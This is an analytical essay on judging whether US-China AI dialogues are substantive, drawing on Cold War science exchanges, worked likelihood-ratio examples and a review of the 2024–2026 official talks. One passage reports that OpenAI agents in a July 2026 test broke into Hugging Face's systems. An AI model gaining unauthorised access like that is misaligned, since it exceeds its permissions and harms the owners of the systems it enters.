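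The ABM Treaty limited missile defences for three decades, until the United States withdrew in 2002. It was also supposed to weaken the motive for building more offensive weapons, but in the ten years after signing it, the United States and the Soviet Union both added thousands of nuclear warheads to their long-range missiles. They might have added even more without the treaty, but there is no way to test this.

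The Biden-Xi statement commits both governments to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but human control may not prevent a catastrophe if the decision relies on a faulty AI system. For example, a president might have ten minutes to decide whether to launch after an AI system combines satellite and radar data and reports a 97 percent chance that missiles are on their way. Even if the system is wrong, both governments have met their commitment as long as the president makes the decision.

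A change in how people prepare for that moment would be better evidence of lower risk. For instance, each country could run exercises in which the AI system gives a false warning, and count how often its officers notice. The results would be secret, but either government could announce that it holds such exercises.

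## Watching what survives when official relations sour

A professor who flies from Boston to Beijing for an AI dialogue in a quiet year gives up a few days. If she makes the same trip a month after a spy scandal, her university may object, a congressional committee may ask why she went, and her hosts may have to explain themselves to their own security services. People who still meet despite these risks probably think the dialogue is worth them.

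Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes this burden from the Chinese side. She writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet directly, and wants them to be able to talk without worrying that doing so will make future travel harder.

In a hypothetical calm year, 95 percent of substantive dialogues and 90 percent of performative ones hold their next meeting, so the meeting has a likelihood ratio barely above 1. After a political shock, the figures fall to 70 and 35 percent, which gives a ratio of 2. An outsider who was 30 percent confident that a dialogue was substantive would then move to 46 percent if it continued and to 17 percent if it stopped. Even with generous numbers, survival is much weaker evidence than a difficult joint experiment.

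### Keeping a record of shocks and meetings

An outsider should list the political shocks and their dates before looking at when the dialogue met. Otherwise it is easy to pick only the quarrels that the dialogue survived. The list of dialogues must also predate the shock, because later lists tend to omit dialogues that have ended. Someone studying the past two years could start with the May 2024 tally of eight unofficial dialogues and find out how many still meet.

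For each planned meeting, the record should include whether it took place on time, late or not at all, and, if it was cancelled, who cancelled it and what reason they gave. Because a dialogue can keep its name after nearly everything else about it has changed or been lost, the record should also include whether people met in person or online, who led each delegation, and what they discussed.

The unofficial talks between Americans and Iranians changed in this way. DiMaggio reports that in 2007 Iran's foreign minister told a group of Americans that Iran was pausing its participation and that its group would change to reflect who now held power in Tehran. Meetings later continued on a smaller scale, but conservative officials and advisers replaced the reformers who had attended for years. Most of the newcomers had little experience with Americans, but they were closer to decision-makers, so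 the change may have made the talks both more awkward and more useful.

Exchanges can shrink around the time of a political shock for other reasons. Those between the American and Soviet academies of sciences fell from 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s. *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), the National Research Council's history of the exchanges, attributes the fall to budget cuts at the American agency that paid for them. Someone who knew only the timing would probably blame the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

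Once the record exists, the outsider can compare the number of meetings before and after the shock. The meetings in this table are invented.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Chance of a fall at least this large if the shock changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unofficial dialogue | 4 | 2 | 34% |
| Official talks between the same countries | 8 | 1 | 2% |
| Ten unofficial dialogues combined | 40 | 20 | Under 1% |

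The unofficial dialogue met four times before the shock and twice after it, a drop that could easily be chance. If the shock had no effect, each of the six meetings was equally likely to fall in either period, and two or fewer would fall in the later period about a third of the time. A drop from forty meetings to twenty would be much harder to put down to luck. Even then, the calculation treats the meetings as independent, and a pandemic could have stopped all ten dialogues at once. It helps to check whether dialogues between China and Europe also slowed down over the same period.

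### Suspended workshops and a new committee in 1980

In January 1980 the Soviet government exiled Andrei Sakharov to the city of Gorky. (The National Research Council's history gives the year as 1979, so the date of a shock is worth checking in sources from the time.) The following month, the council of the US National Academy of Sciences voted 10 to 3 to suspend joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new initiatives with the Soviet Academy for six months. According to Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980), the first meeting affected was an Arizona conference on lasers, to which the organisers had invited 20 Americans and 15 Soviet scientists. The Academy kept extending the suspension until 1985.

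The council let individual scientists decide by conscience whether to visit, and such visits continued. Doel (2025), in *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication*, describes a group of American climate researchers who had already accepted an invitation to a symposium in Siberia that summer. The State Department unofficially offered them a way out. Some refused to go on principle, while others thought personal contacts mattered more in a crisis, and four of them went.

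In May 1980, three months into the suspension, the Academy set up a 16-member Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC). The Academy's council considered this work important enough to exempt from the ban on new initiatives. American and Soviet specialists held an exploratory meeting in June 1981 and their first full meeting in January 1982. By 2004, the two academies' committees had met 30 times.

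CISAC was created after Sakharov's arrest, so it didn't strictly survive that shock. But starting such a dialogue in 1980 was probably harder than continuing an old one, since the Academy had just cancelled workshops on subjects as harmless as experimental psychology. An outsider who looked only at the total number of exchanges would have seen a decline and missed CISAC, the most interesting development.

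The Soviet scientists took less of a risk. A top-secret Party file, translated in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016), shows that the Central Committee's secretariat approved preliminary talks in December 1980 and required the Central Committee to confirm the delegation's membership and instructions. The Soviet Academy had told the Party that the Americans saw the talks as one way to restore the meetings the American side had broken off. Because the Soviet scientists attended with the Party's approval, their presence revealed less about how much they valued the dialogue.

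It isn't obvious that the Academy should have kept the other exchanges going. Abrams recalls in *The Scientist* that the Soviet dissident Yuri Orlov told one of the Academy's committees in 1986 that rejecting scientific contacts for moral reasons was the right thing to do. But the Academy's leaders had found their links with the Soviet Academy too weak to press it effectively about imprisoned scientists, and they had already resumed broad cooperation in 1985, while Sakharov was still in exile.

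### Channels that governments cut because they matter

In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories began working together on protecting nuclear material and verifying arms control agreements. The American government authorised the programme in 1994. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), who helped create the programme and ran the Los Alamos laboratory until 1997, considers a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 its most important activity. Scientists there showed Chinese officials how to combine several technologies into one system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material.

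The exchanges ended soon afterwards. A House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen the designs of advanced American warheads, and the story reached the front pages in March 1999. American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government broke off relations with the American laboratories for several years. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) dates the exchanges to 1995 to 1998, so they seem to have stopped before most of the public heard the allegations. Hecker writes that the exchanges have never recovered.

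Contacts that involved fewer secrets survived better. Chinese weapons scientists continued to meet with CISAC, which had added a dialogue with China in 1988, and with American academics, including the Stanford political scientist John Lewis. American and Chinese civil nuclear power regulators also kept working together.

Survival alone is a poor measure of these contacts' substance. The academics' talks outlasted the laboratories' programme, but the laboratories were the ones showing people how to protect plutonium from theft. Di Capua (1999), in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, argued that the programme was only just beginning to benefit national security when the government suspended it. He worked on arms control at Livermore, one of the laboratories involved, so one would expect him to defend it.

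The Cox committee would have replied that the exchanges ended because they were dangerous. It alleged that Chinese visitors used them to identify and target American weapons scientists. Di Capua answered that the laboratories had recognised this risk from the start and taken steps to manage it, which the committee's report didn't discuss. A separate government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained warhead secrets by spying, but still urged the government to weigh the risks of scientific contacts against their possible value for nuclear safety. The cancellation is therefore evidence that the programme mattered to somebody, but it isn't evidence that the programme made anyone safer.

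Governments also cancel useful talks to punish each other. On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate change and illegal drugs.

One of the cancelled channels was the meetings under the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which followed an earlier crisis over Taiwan. The South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi’s Taiwan trip* describes the three sets of talks as stabilisers for the relationship. Beijing cancelled them when the two militaries were most likely to need them. According to China Daily, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman called the countermeasures a "necessary warning".

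Perry World House's *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* notes that the eight measures fell on fields important to the Biden administration. Cancelling a meeting that the Americans didn't care about would have been a poor warning. In July 2024 China used the same method, suspending official talks on arms control and nonproliferation in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

This can reverse the meaning of the test. In the earlier example, 70 percent of substantive dialogues and 35 percent of performative ones survived a shock. If governments cut so many valuable channels that only 35 percent of the substantive ones survive, the likelihood ratio is 1 and survival is not evidence either way. If only 25 percent survive, survival makes a dialogue slightly more likely to be performative.

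This mistake is most likely with official talks, because a government can cancel them with one announcement that everyone will notice. Cancelling a quiet Track II dialogue is less useful as a public warning, since hardly anyone would know it had stopped. If such a dialogue ends after a shock, it is more likely that the participants, their employers or their funders no longer thought it worth the trouble.

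### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's security centre, CISS, is the best AI example because it has lasted through several bad periods in US-China relations and its organisers have published a fair amount about it. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led the two teams at the start. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for it.

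They first met in Beijing on 23 October 2019, during the trade war of Donald Trump's first term. The second round was in Munich on 14 February 2020, with some Chinese scholars joining by video. The pandemic moved the third and fourth rounds online, on 31 October 2020 and 20 April 2021, according to CISS. Fu and Allen (2020) wrote in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* that the first three rounds each lasted a day and dealt with military systems that use AI.

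The participants wanted to understand how each country decides whether to use AI in its national security systems, and whether the two countries could agree on limits. Brookings reported in 2024 that, besides their shared view on nuclear weapons, they had come to agree that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. They also agreed that such weapons should be used in line with the laws of war, particularly the rules on distinguishing soldiers from civilians and on keeping harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain.

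At the ninth round, in Munich on 18 February 2024, the two teams discussed the first six entries in a glossary, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They set the definitions that each government had published side by side, rather than look for one vague enough for everyone to accept. This was sensible, but modest for a group that had been meeting for more than four years. Members of both delegations have since gone further and co-written *Steps Toward AI Governance in the Military Domain*, published by Brookings.

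There had been 11 rounds of the dialogue by 10 January 2025, when Brookings held a public event about it, and the next was due in Munich in February. The published dates are enough for a rough comparison.

| Period | Rounds held | Length | Rounds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round, to 20 April 2021 | 3 (second to fourth) | 18 months | 2.0 |
| From then to 18 February 2024 | 5 (fifth to ninth) | 34 months | 1.8 |
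| From then to 10 January 2025 | 2 (tenth and eleventh) | 11 months | 2.2 |

The dialogue seems to have kept almost exactly its earlier pace through the middle period, which includes Pelosi's visit and China's countermeasures. However, the table would look the same if the teams had met four times before August 2022 and then not at all until February 2024. An outsider would need the dates of the fifth to eighth rounds to rule this out. The number of rounds is also very small. If the normal pace had fallen by half, to one round a year, and meetings occurred at random, there would still be about a one in six chance of five or more rounds in 34 months.

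The record of who attended is a little more encouraging. By early 2025, a former under secretary of defence from the Biden administration had led the American delegation for about two years, so the Americans had not replaced their general with someone junior. The subjects seem to have widened too. On the Brookings podcast in July 2026, Edelman said both countries were worried about terrorists or criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He had just appeared on stage with Xiao, his Chinese counterpart, at a UN conference in Geneva.

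Edelman said the dialogue has survived because it depends on "mutual interest" rather than mutual trust. The two governments don't trust each other on AI, but each could suffer if an AI system set off a conflict that neither wanted. He thinks this is why American and Chinese experts can keep talking while the rest of the relationship gets worse, as American and Soviet experts did at times during the Cold War.

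If he is right, a quarrel over Taiwan should do the dialogue little damage, because an accidental war would be no less dangerous. The dialogue would suffer more if one side stopped worrying about AI or found a better way to discuss it. This can be tested now that the governments have decided to resume official talks, after a two-year gap during which the unofficial dialogue carried on. If well-connected participants stop coming once officials are meeting regularly, the dialogue was probably a substitute for official talks. If they keep coming, it must offer something that the official talks don't.

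A less flattering explanation for the same record is that neither government has much reason to stop the meetings, since both can deny any connection with what the participants agree. Some meetings were also easy to attend, even when relations were bad. The second and ninth rounds took place in Munich in February, when many of the sort of people who join these dialogues are already in the city for its annual security conference.

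### Useful, harmless or good for somebody's image

In early 1980, a few weeks after Sakharov's exile, scientists from East and West spent two weeks at a forum in Hamburg. Its executive secretary told *Nature* it was a sign of success that everyone had stayed and that they had produced a final statement. The statement supported human rights in general terms but did not mention Sakharov. The scientists may have stayed because the discussions were valuable, because the forum threatened nobody, or because each government wanted to be seen there.

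A dialogue that survives because it is useful should have outsiders who would complain if it stopped. Officials might ask participants for a briefing soon after relations sour, or an institute might send its busiest expert even though a junior colleague is free. Participants would probably also discuss the quarrel, at least where it affects their subject. If two drones collide, for instance, and a dialogue on military AI spends its next meeting on AI in education, it has survived by avoiding the subject it was set up to discuss.

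That drift towards safe topics is the main sign of a dialogue that governments tolerate because it is harmless. Delegations may also become more junior, and nobody bothers to attack the meetings in the press. Such a dialogue can still be worth a small grant if it keeps people in touch until relations improve, but its survival doesn't show that it has reduced any risk.

When a dialogue mainly serves one side's image, that side usually publicises it more during a crisis. A government under criticism can point to the meeting as proof that it is reasonable and not isolated. Sakharov had a similar worry about Pugwash. According to *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, he complained in a 1982 letter that Soviet delegates acted as "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine" instead of as independent scientists.

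The two sides may have different reasons for continuing. The Americans on CISAC thought the danger of nuclear war made talks essential, while Soviet officials may also have welcomed them as a way out of isolation.

### Whether anyone used the contact

In a crisis, the best evidence that a dialogue is substantive is that somebody used it to respond to the crisis. A participant might ask a counterpart whether a strange military movement was an exercise, pass on an official's question, or explain why a proposal had offended people. This test mostly works even when governments cut valuable channels, because participants can still phone each other after the meetings have stopped.

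CISAC's defenders claim that it passed this test. The National Academies describe it as a channel for discussing arms control when the two governments weren't doing so. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev calls Velikhov, who chaired the Soviet committee, "a very important alternative channel" during the sanctions that followed the invasion of Afghanistan. Velikhov told Russian Peace and Democracy in 1997 that the committees met twice a year and that the most important time was probably 1983.

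These are participants praising their own work, and they don't quote a single message. But von Hippel's article in Physics Today gives a result that outsiders can check. He writes that the academies' discussions helped persuade the Soviet government to announce in August 1983 that it would stop testing anti-satellite weapons. The same month, it proposed a treaty at the United Nations that drew substantially on a model treaty by two American physicists, one of whom, Richard Garwin, was active in CISAC. The matching text makes this more convincing than a general claim about keeping channels open, though von Hippel was a leading figure in American contacts with Soviet scientists.

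Hecker gives a smaller but clearer example from after the break between the nuclear laboratories. Lewis had kept his Chinese contacts, and in January 2004 Hecker used them to arrange a meeting in Beijing with Hu Side, a former head of China's weapons laboratory. He learned that cooperation was blocked because General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of Chinese nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter from the American government stating that the earlier exchanges had been legal and "mutually beneficial".

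Hecker later learned from Hu why the general wouldn't give way. Many Chinese people had believed the Cox committee's claims, and the pioneers of the weapons programme felt humiliated when even friends and relatives seemed to think they had copied their work from the Americans. Officials in the Bush administration were willing to call the exchanges legal but not beneficial, so the laboratories never resumed their cooperation. The contact had still worked, since without it the Americans might not have known that the dispute was over one word.

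The AI dialogues had a chance to show something similar in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Xiao writes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the incident, and presents this as a reason for the two countries to cooperate. But anyone can download an open-source model without speaking to its developer. She doesn't mention any conversation between participants in the dialogues, although she proposes that agencies in both countries name emergency contacts for such incidents.

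Participants may have talked privately, and Xiao might have had good reasons not to mention it. A funder could find out by asking each participant, within a month of the incident, whom they contacted in the other country, what they asked, how long the answer took, and whether anyone acted differently as a result. If nobody sent a message, the funder should ask why. Participants may have thought the attack didn't concern the other country, or they may not have had a phone number. If an American participant asked a Chinese counterpart that week whether Chinese companies had seen similar attacks, and got a direct answer by the next day, that would be better evidence of substance than several more years of regular meetings.

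## A worked assessment of the official US-China AI talks, 2024 to 2026

By 21 November 2026, the American and Chinese governments were known to have held one formal meeting devoted to AI. They had twice agreed to hold more, and had promised to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI at three summits in about six months. Outsiders therefore have plenty of announcements to assess, but little information about what officials did between announcements.

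### What the talks were meant to change

The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations led by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. His account of its purpose has changed. In May 2026, AI Safety in China reported that he wanted to stop powerful AI models from reaching non-state actors such as terrorists. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covered a speech on 10 November in which he said he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

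These aims fit two of the routes to lower risk, which are building a crisis contact and working out measures that governments could adopt. If the first succeeds, officials in each capital will know whom to call and when, and if the second does, someone will test a model differently because of what the other side explained.

The baseline for the contact is low because the two governments had no official channel for AI incidents before these talks. The baseline for human control is higher because neither government is publicly known to have planned to let an AI system start a major military operation. A promise not to do so may therefore change nothing.

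### Geneva and the two-year gap

The two governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department's envoy for emerging technology led the American team. China's foreign ministry sent its department for North America and Oceania rather than its arms control department. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington wanted a specialist channel for AI risks. This may be why Hass remembered the two sides arriving with different ideas of the agenda.

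Afterwards the Americans called the discussions "candid and constructive", but the published accounts show no sign of candour in the stricter sense. Both sides repeated their official positions. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about restrictions on chips. The talks produced no joint statement or project. Six months later the two presidents affirmed the need for human control of nuclear weapons, but nobody has firmly traced that statement to Geneva.

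The talks then lapsed. The Asia Society reports that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post behind it survived the change of American administration. Beijing didn't cancel the talks in protest, as it had cancelled military talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. When neither side revives a channel for two years, a likely explanation is that few officials found it useful. But new presidents drop many of their predecessors' projects, including good ones, so the lapse is only weak evidence that the Geneva talks weren't useful.

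### Beijing announces a dialogue

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed that their governments would start a dialogue on AI. The White House published a fact sheet aimed at workers, farmers and industry, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). It had not formally announced the dialogue when Geopolitechs covered the Chinese statement. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found "a mutually useful ambiguity", in which both claimed stability but meant different things by it.

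Trump and Bessent confirmed the AI talks in interviews. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to propose them while the two countries were competing. This was a frank account of the main obstacle, but he gave it to American viewers, so it isn't evidence of how openly anyone spoke in the meeting.

Bessent made the most checkable promise of the period when he indicated that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, or by around the middle of July. On 21 July, according to Asia Times (2026), Reuters was still reporting the dialogue as a plan. The first detailed work to become public seems to have been Bessent's discussion of an incident channel with Chinese officials in September, on the weekend before the next summit. A two-month delay is common in diplomacy, and this one was noticeable only because he had given a timetable.

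### The two September texts

The governments came closer to agreeing on a text in Washington that month. The White House published the American version late on a Friday night in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The American wording in the table comes from *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), and the Chinese foreign ministry's wording comes from The Straits Times.

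| Item | Chinese text | American text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "China-US AI Dialogue" | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to AI" | "risks and benefits related to SI" |
| Warning system | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" |
| Next exchange | In November | By November |
| What to call the technology | Uses "AI" | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" |

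Apart from the name, the two foreign ministries' texts match almost word for word, so officials had probably negotiated the wording together. This is an improvement on May, when only one government made an announcement.

The name would matter if someone later used it to limit which incidents the channel covers. Most engineers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people, so a lawyer could argue that an ordinary AI agent gaining unauthorized access to a hospital's computers wasn't a "super intelligence" incident. The White House probably didn't intend that limit, since Trump uses the new term for all AI. The two governments could easily clarify the scope by listing a few examples.

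Neither government has explained what counts as an incident or what it would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, told the news agency AFP that the real questions were whether the text defined an incident and who would sit at each end. He wondered whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify.

A government gives up nothing by agreeing to set up a channel, but to use it, an American official might have to admit to Beijing that an American company had lost control of its product.

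A new Board of Trade, which is to oversee tariff cuts, offers a comparison from the same summit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the board had begun operating that week. China's commerce ministry said the board first met by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. So "operating" can mean very little. But the ministry announced the meeting within a week of its taking place, and an outsider can reasonably look for a similar announcement about AI.

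### What the two sides reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese readout carried by the state newspaper Global Times (2026).

No American account of the meeting had appeared by the next day, when Bloomberg published a report that ran in The Straits Times as *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A White House fact sheet on the whole trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), followed on 20 November. Reporters got the American version of the AI discussion from Bessent's CNBC interview the same day. His remarks are in a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed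 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

| Question | Bessent | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Who committed to it? | Both presidents agreed | Xi said both countries should do it |
| What does it cover? | Military decisions | AI in general |
| What must people do? | Be "involved" | Keep "control" |

Bessent also changed his description of the agreement within a few sentences. He first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions", then in "major military actions", and finally said that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human involved. The first version might require a person to approve each shot from an automatic gun that shoots down incoming drones, but the last would not.

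An outsider can safely conclude that Xi raised human control and that Bessent returned believing the two presidents had agreed on it. Confirmation from the Pentagon or China's defence ministry would help, because Bessent, as Treasury secretary, has no authority over weapons.

Trump was vaguer. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, a Czech report, says he favoured safeguards "at least on a minimal basis". Asked what that meant, he replied that he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions. The next day in Washington, he announced that they would do "some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

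Still, Trump's position had moved. In May he had found guardrails hard to reconcile with competition, and in September he had been reluctant to add any. If the talks persuaded him, they had a real effect. But growing technology outages in the United States had also put him under pressure, and he had just replaced the White House's cyber director because of them. The outages explain the change at least as well as anything Xi told him.

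As reported, neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese readout mentions a separate AI session in Shenzhen or the exchange of testing practices that Bessent had expected ten days earlier. The September texts set a deadline of the end of November for the exchange, so as of 21 November officials still had nine days to hold it.

### Did the talks survive a shock?

On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries' data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but the presidents still discussed AI when they met.

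This is a weak survival test, because even an AI dialogue with no content would probably have survived that week. Beijing had strong reasons to keep the summit going whatever it thought of AI safety. A trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told Bloomberg that China needed to stop a spiral of export controls and that Trump was Xi's best hope of doing so.

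The restrictions also show that the two subjects are closely connected on the American side. Bloomberg reports that Bessent's department helped draft them. When he announced the military understanding in an interview, he also argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead.

The table collects the signs by date.

| Sign | Geneva, May 2024 | Beijing, May 2026 | Washington, September 2026 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
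|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | Each side repeated its known complaints | Trump admitted on television that competition makes guardrails hard | None reported | Trump admitted that he and Xi had not discussed definitions |
| Precision | No joint text | An agreement to talk | A month for the next exchange, but no definition of an incident | Three versions of one rule, all from Bessent |
| Cost | Little beyond officials' time | Little | Little until somebody has to use the channel | Little unless a military changes its plans |
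| Technical work | None announced | None announced | None announced | An expected exchange of testing practices, with no report that it happened |
| Effect on policy | A nuclear statement six months later, with no proven link | None known | None known | Trump now favours joint guardrails, perhaps for other reasons |
| Survival | Lapsed for two years | Restarted, later than Bessent had indicated | AI stayed on the agenda | Discussed three days after new chip restrictions |

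### Combining signs that share a cause

Five items in this record point towards substance: the May agreement to talk, the September dialogue, the incident channel, the discussion of AI despite the chip restrictions, and the promise of joint guardrails. Multiplying their likelihood ratios together would be a mistake, because both presidents wanted a friendly year, and that alone could explain all five.

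Some invented numbers show how large the mistake can be. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the presidents want a friendly year if the talks are substantive, and a 60 percent chance if they are performative. Each of the five signs has a 90 percent chance of appearing in a friendly year and a 20 percent chance in an unfriendly one, whether or not the talks are substantive.

Any one sign then appears 83 percent of the time if the talks are substantive (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) and 62 percent if they are performative (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2), a ratio of 1.34. Someone who multiplies the ratios for all five signs together gets 4.3, which raises a 30 percent belief that the talks are substantive to 65 percent.

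The correct calculation uses the probability that all five appear together, which is 53 percent for substantive talks and 35 percent for performative ones. That ratio of only 1.5 should raise the outsider's belief to 39 percent. Adding more warm announcements cannot push the ratio past 1.5, because at most they prove that the presidents wanted a friendly year, which is itself only 1.5 times as likely if the talks are substantive.

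An outsider who doesn't want to build a model can take the signs one at a time and ask how surprising each would be to someone who already knew about the earlier ones. In this example, the ratios are 1.34 for the first sign, 1.09 for the second and 1.02 for the third. A reader who already knows about the hugs and the airport welcome should therefore hardly change their view when Trump promises joint guardrails.

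The evidence against substance needs the same treatment. Four things are missing: a lasting Geneva channel, a definition of an incident, a publicly named contact and a reported exchange of testing practices. They could all be missing because neither government has offices able to do the work. The assumed chance that both lack such offices is 60 percent if the talks are substantive and 80 percent if they are performative. Without such offices, each item has a 95 percent chance of being missing. With them, the chance is still 50 percent, partly because governments don't publicize these things.

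Bessent's military understanding, scored on its own, gets a ratio of 1.2. It covers more than nuclear weapons, but only one side has described it as an agreement.

| Evidence | Ratio if each sign counts separately | Ratio after allowing for a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Five friendly signs | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Four missing items | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Military understanding | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| All of it | 3.30 | 1.39 |
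| New chance, starting from 30% | 59% | 37% |

An outsider using the careless method would conclude that the talks are probably substantive, but the corrected method would raise their confidence only slightly. A sceptic who initially thought there was a 10 percent chance that the talks were substantive would end at 13 percent, and an optimist who started at 60 would end at 68, so two and a half years of evidence wouldn't settle their disagreement.

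The most important guess is how often leaders want a friendly year when the AI talks are empty. If that is also 90 percent, which is quite possible when both countries need a trade truce, the five friendly signs are not evidence that the talks are substantive, and the final figure is 28 percent.

### The case that the talks are substantive

Analysts who defend the talks mostly argue that nobody should have expected more by now. Several of them spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, before Shenzhen. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic aim was to start discussing how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no breakthrough but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

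Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested at a panel discussion that September's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. If he is right, even a worthwhile dialogue would produce results this limited in its first year, and the missing details should count for less than they do in the table.

Chinese commentators make this case too. Fudan University (2026) published an assessment in May that credited the Beijing summit with helping to move discussion of AI into a more pragmatic framework. Wu Xinbo, a dean at the same university, told Global Times after Shenzhen that the presidents had reached consensus on a range of issues and that working teams should now make sure it was put into practice. He was defending the summits, but his advice implies that much of the work is still to come.

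Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more room to approve AI talks, which is one reason the opening might be real on the American side. If he is right, a Chinese model that matched the best American ones could quickly remove that confidence and, with it, some of the room for talks. Chan also considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

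### The case that they are display

Zhu Feng, a dean at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen summit the friendliest of the year's meetings between Trump and Xi, but he told Bloomberg that summits were unlikely to bring "any substantive change" and that nobody should have excessive illusions. His skepticism is a little more persuasive than the same remark from an American opponent of the talks, because he is a Chinese academic and Chinese officials were calling the talks positive and constructive. He was discussing the whole relationship, though, and two countries can keep an emergency phone line while remaining rivals.

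Another Chinese professor, Cui Fan, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Global Times, 2026) quotes him and also reports Trump's remark at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent would probably agree with Cui's description, but it isn't clear that Beijing would accept such an arrangement. Cai Cuihong of Fudan wrote in May that China would not agree to be "folded passively" into risk-assessment systems that the United States had designed alone.

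Each country's sceptics also tend to believe that the other side needs the talks more. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators argued in July that the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was getting the upper hand. Meanwhile, Trump was telling Americans that they were leading "by a lot".

Kimmel gives the best historical reason for doubt. In 2015 the two governments promised not to support cyber theft of trade secrets intended to give their companies an advantage. The promise was unenforceable and short-lived because it depended on intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge. "Human involvement" could fail in the same way if nobody agrees on how much involvement is enough.

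### The missing offices

The Asia Society, whose explanation doesn't fit neatly into either camp, argues that even sincere leaders would struggle because, in both countries, the people who understand advanced AI models are not the people with authority. A summit therefore produces a channel that nobody can turn into a lasting process.

The American government's largest group of model testers works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. CAISI can't stop a company from releasing a model, and its agreements with companies are voluntary. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new director after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency has far more influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward partner for Chinese scientists.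 Bessent has the president's confidence but only a small staff.

China has no obvious counterpart to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutes, some of which test models, but the network itself doesn't. The foreign ministry can negotiate but can't give orders to the security services, the army or the economic planners.

Given this argument, an outsider should be less ready to treat missing details as proof of bad faith. But it doesn't make the talks more substantive, and a government that cared enough could hire the staff.

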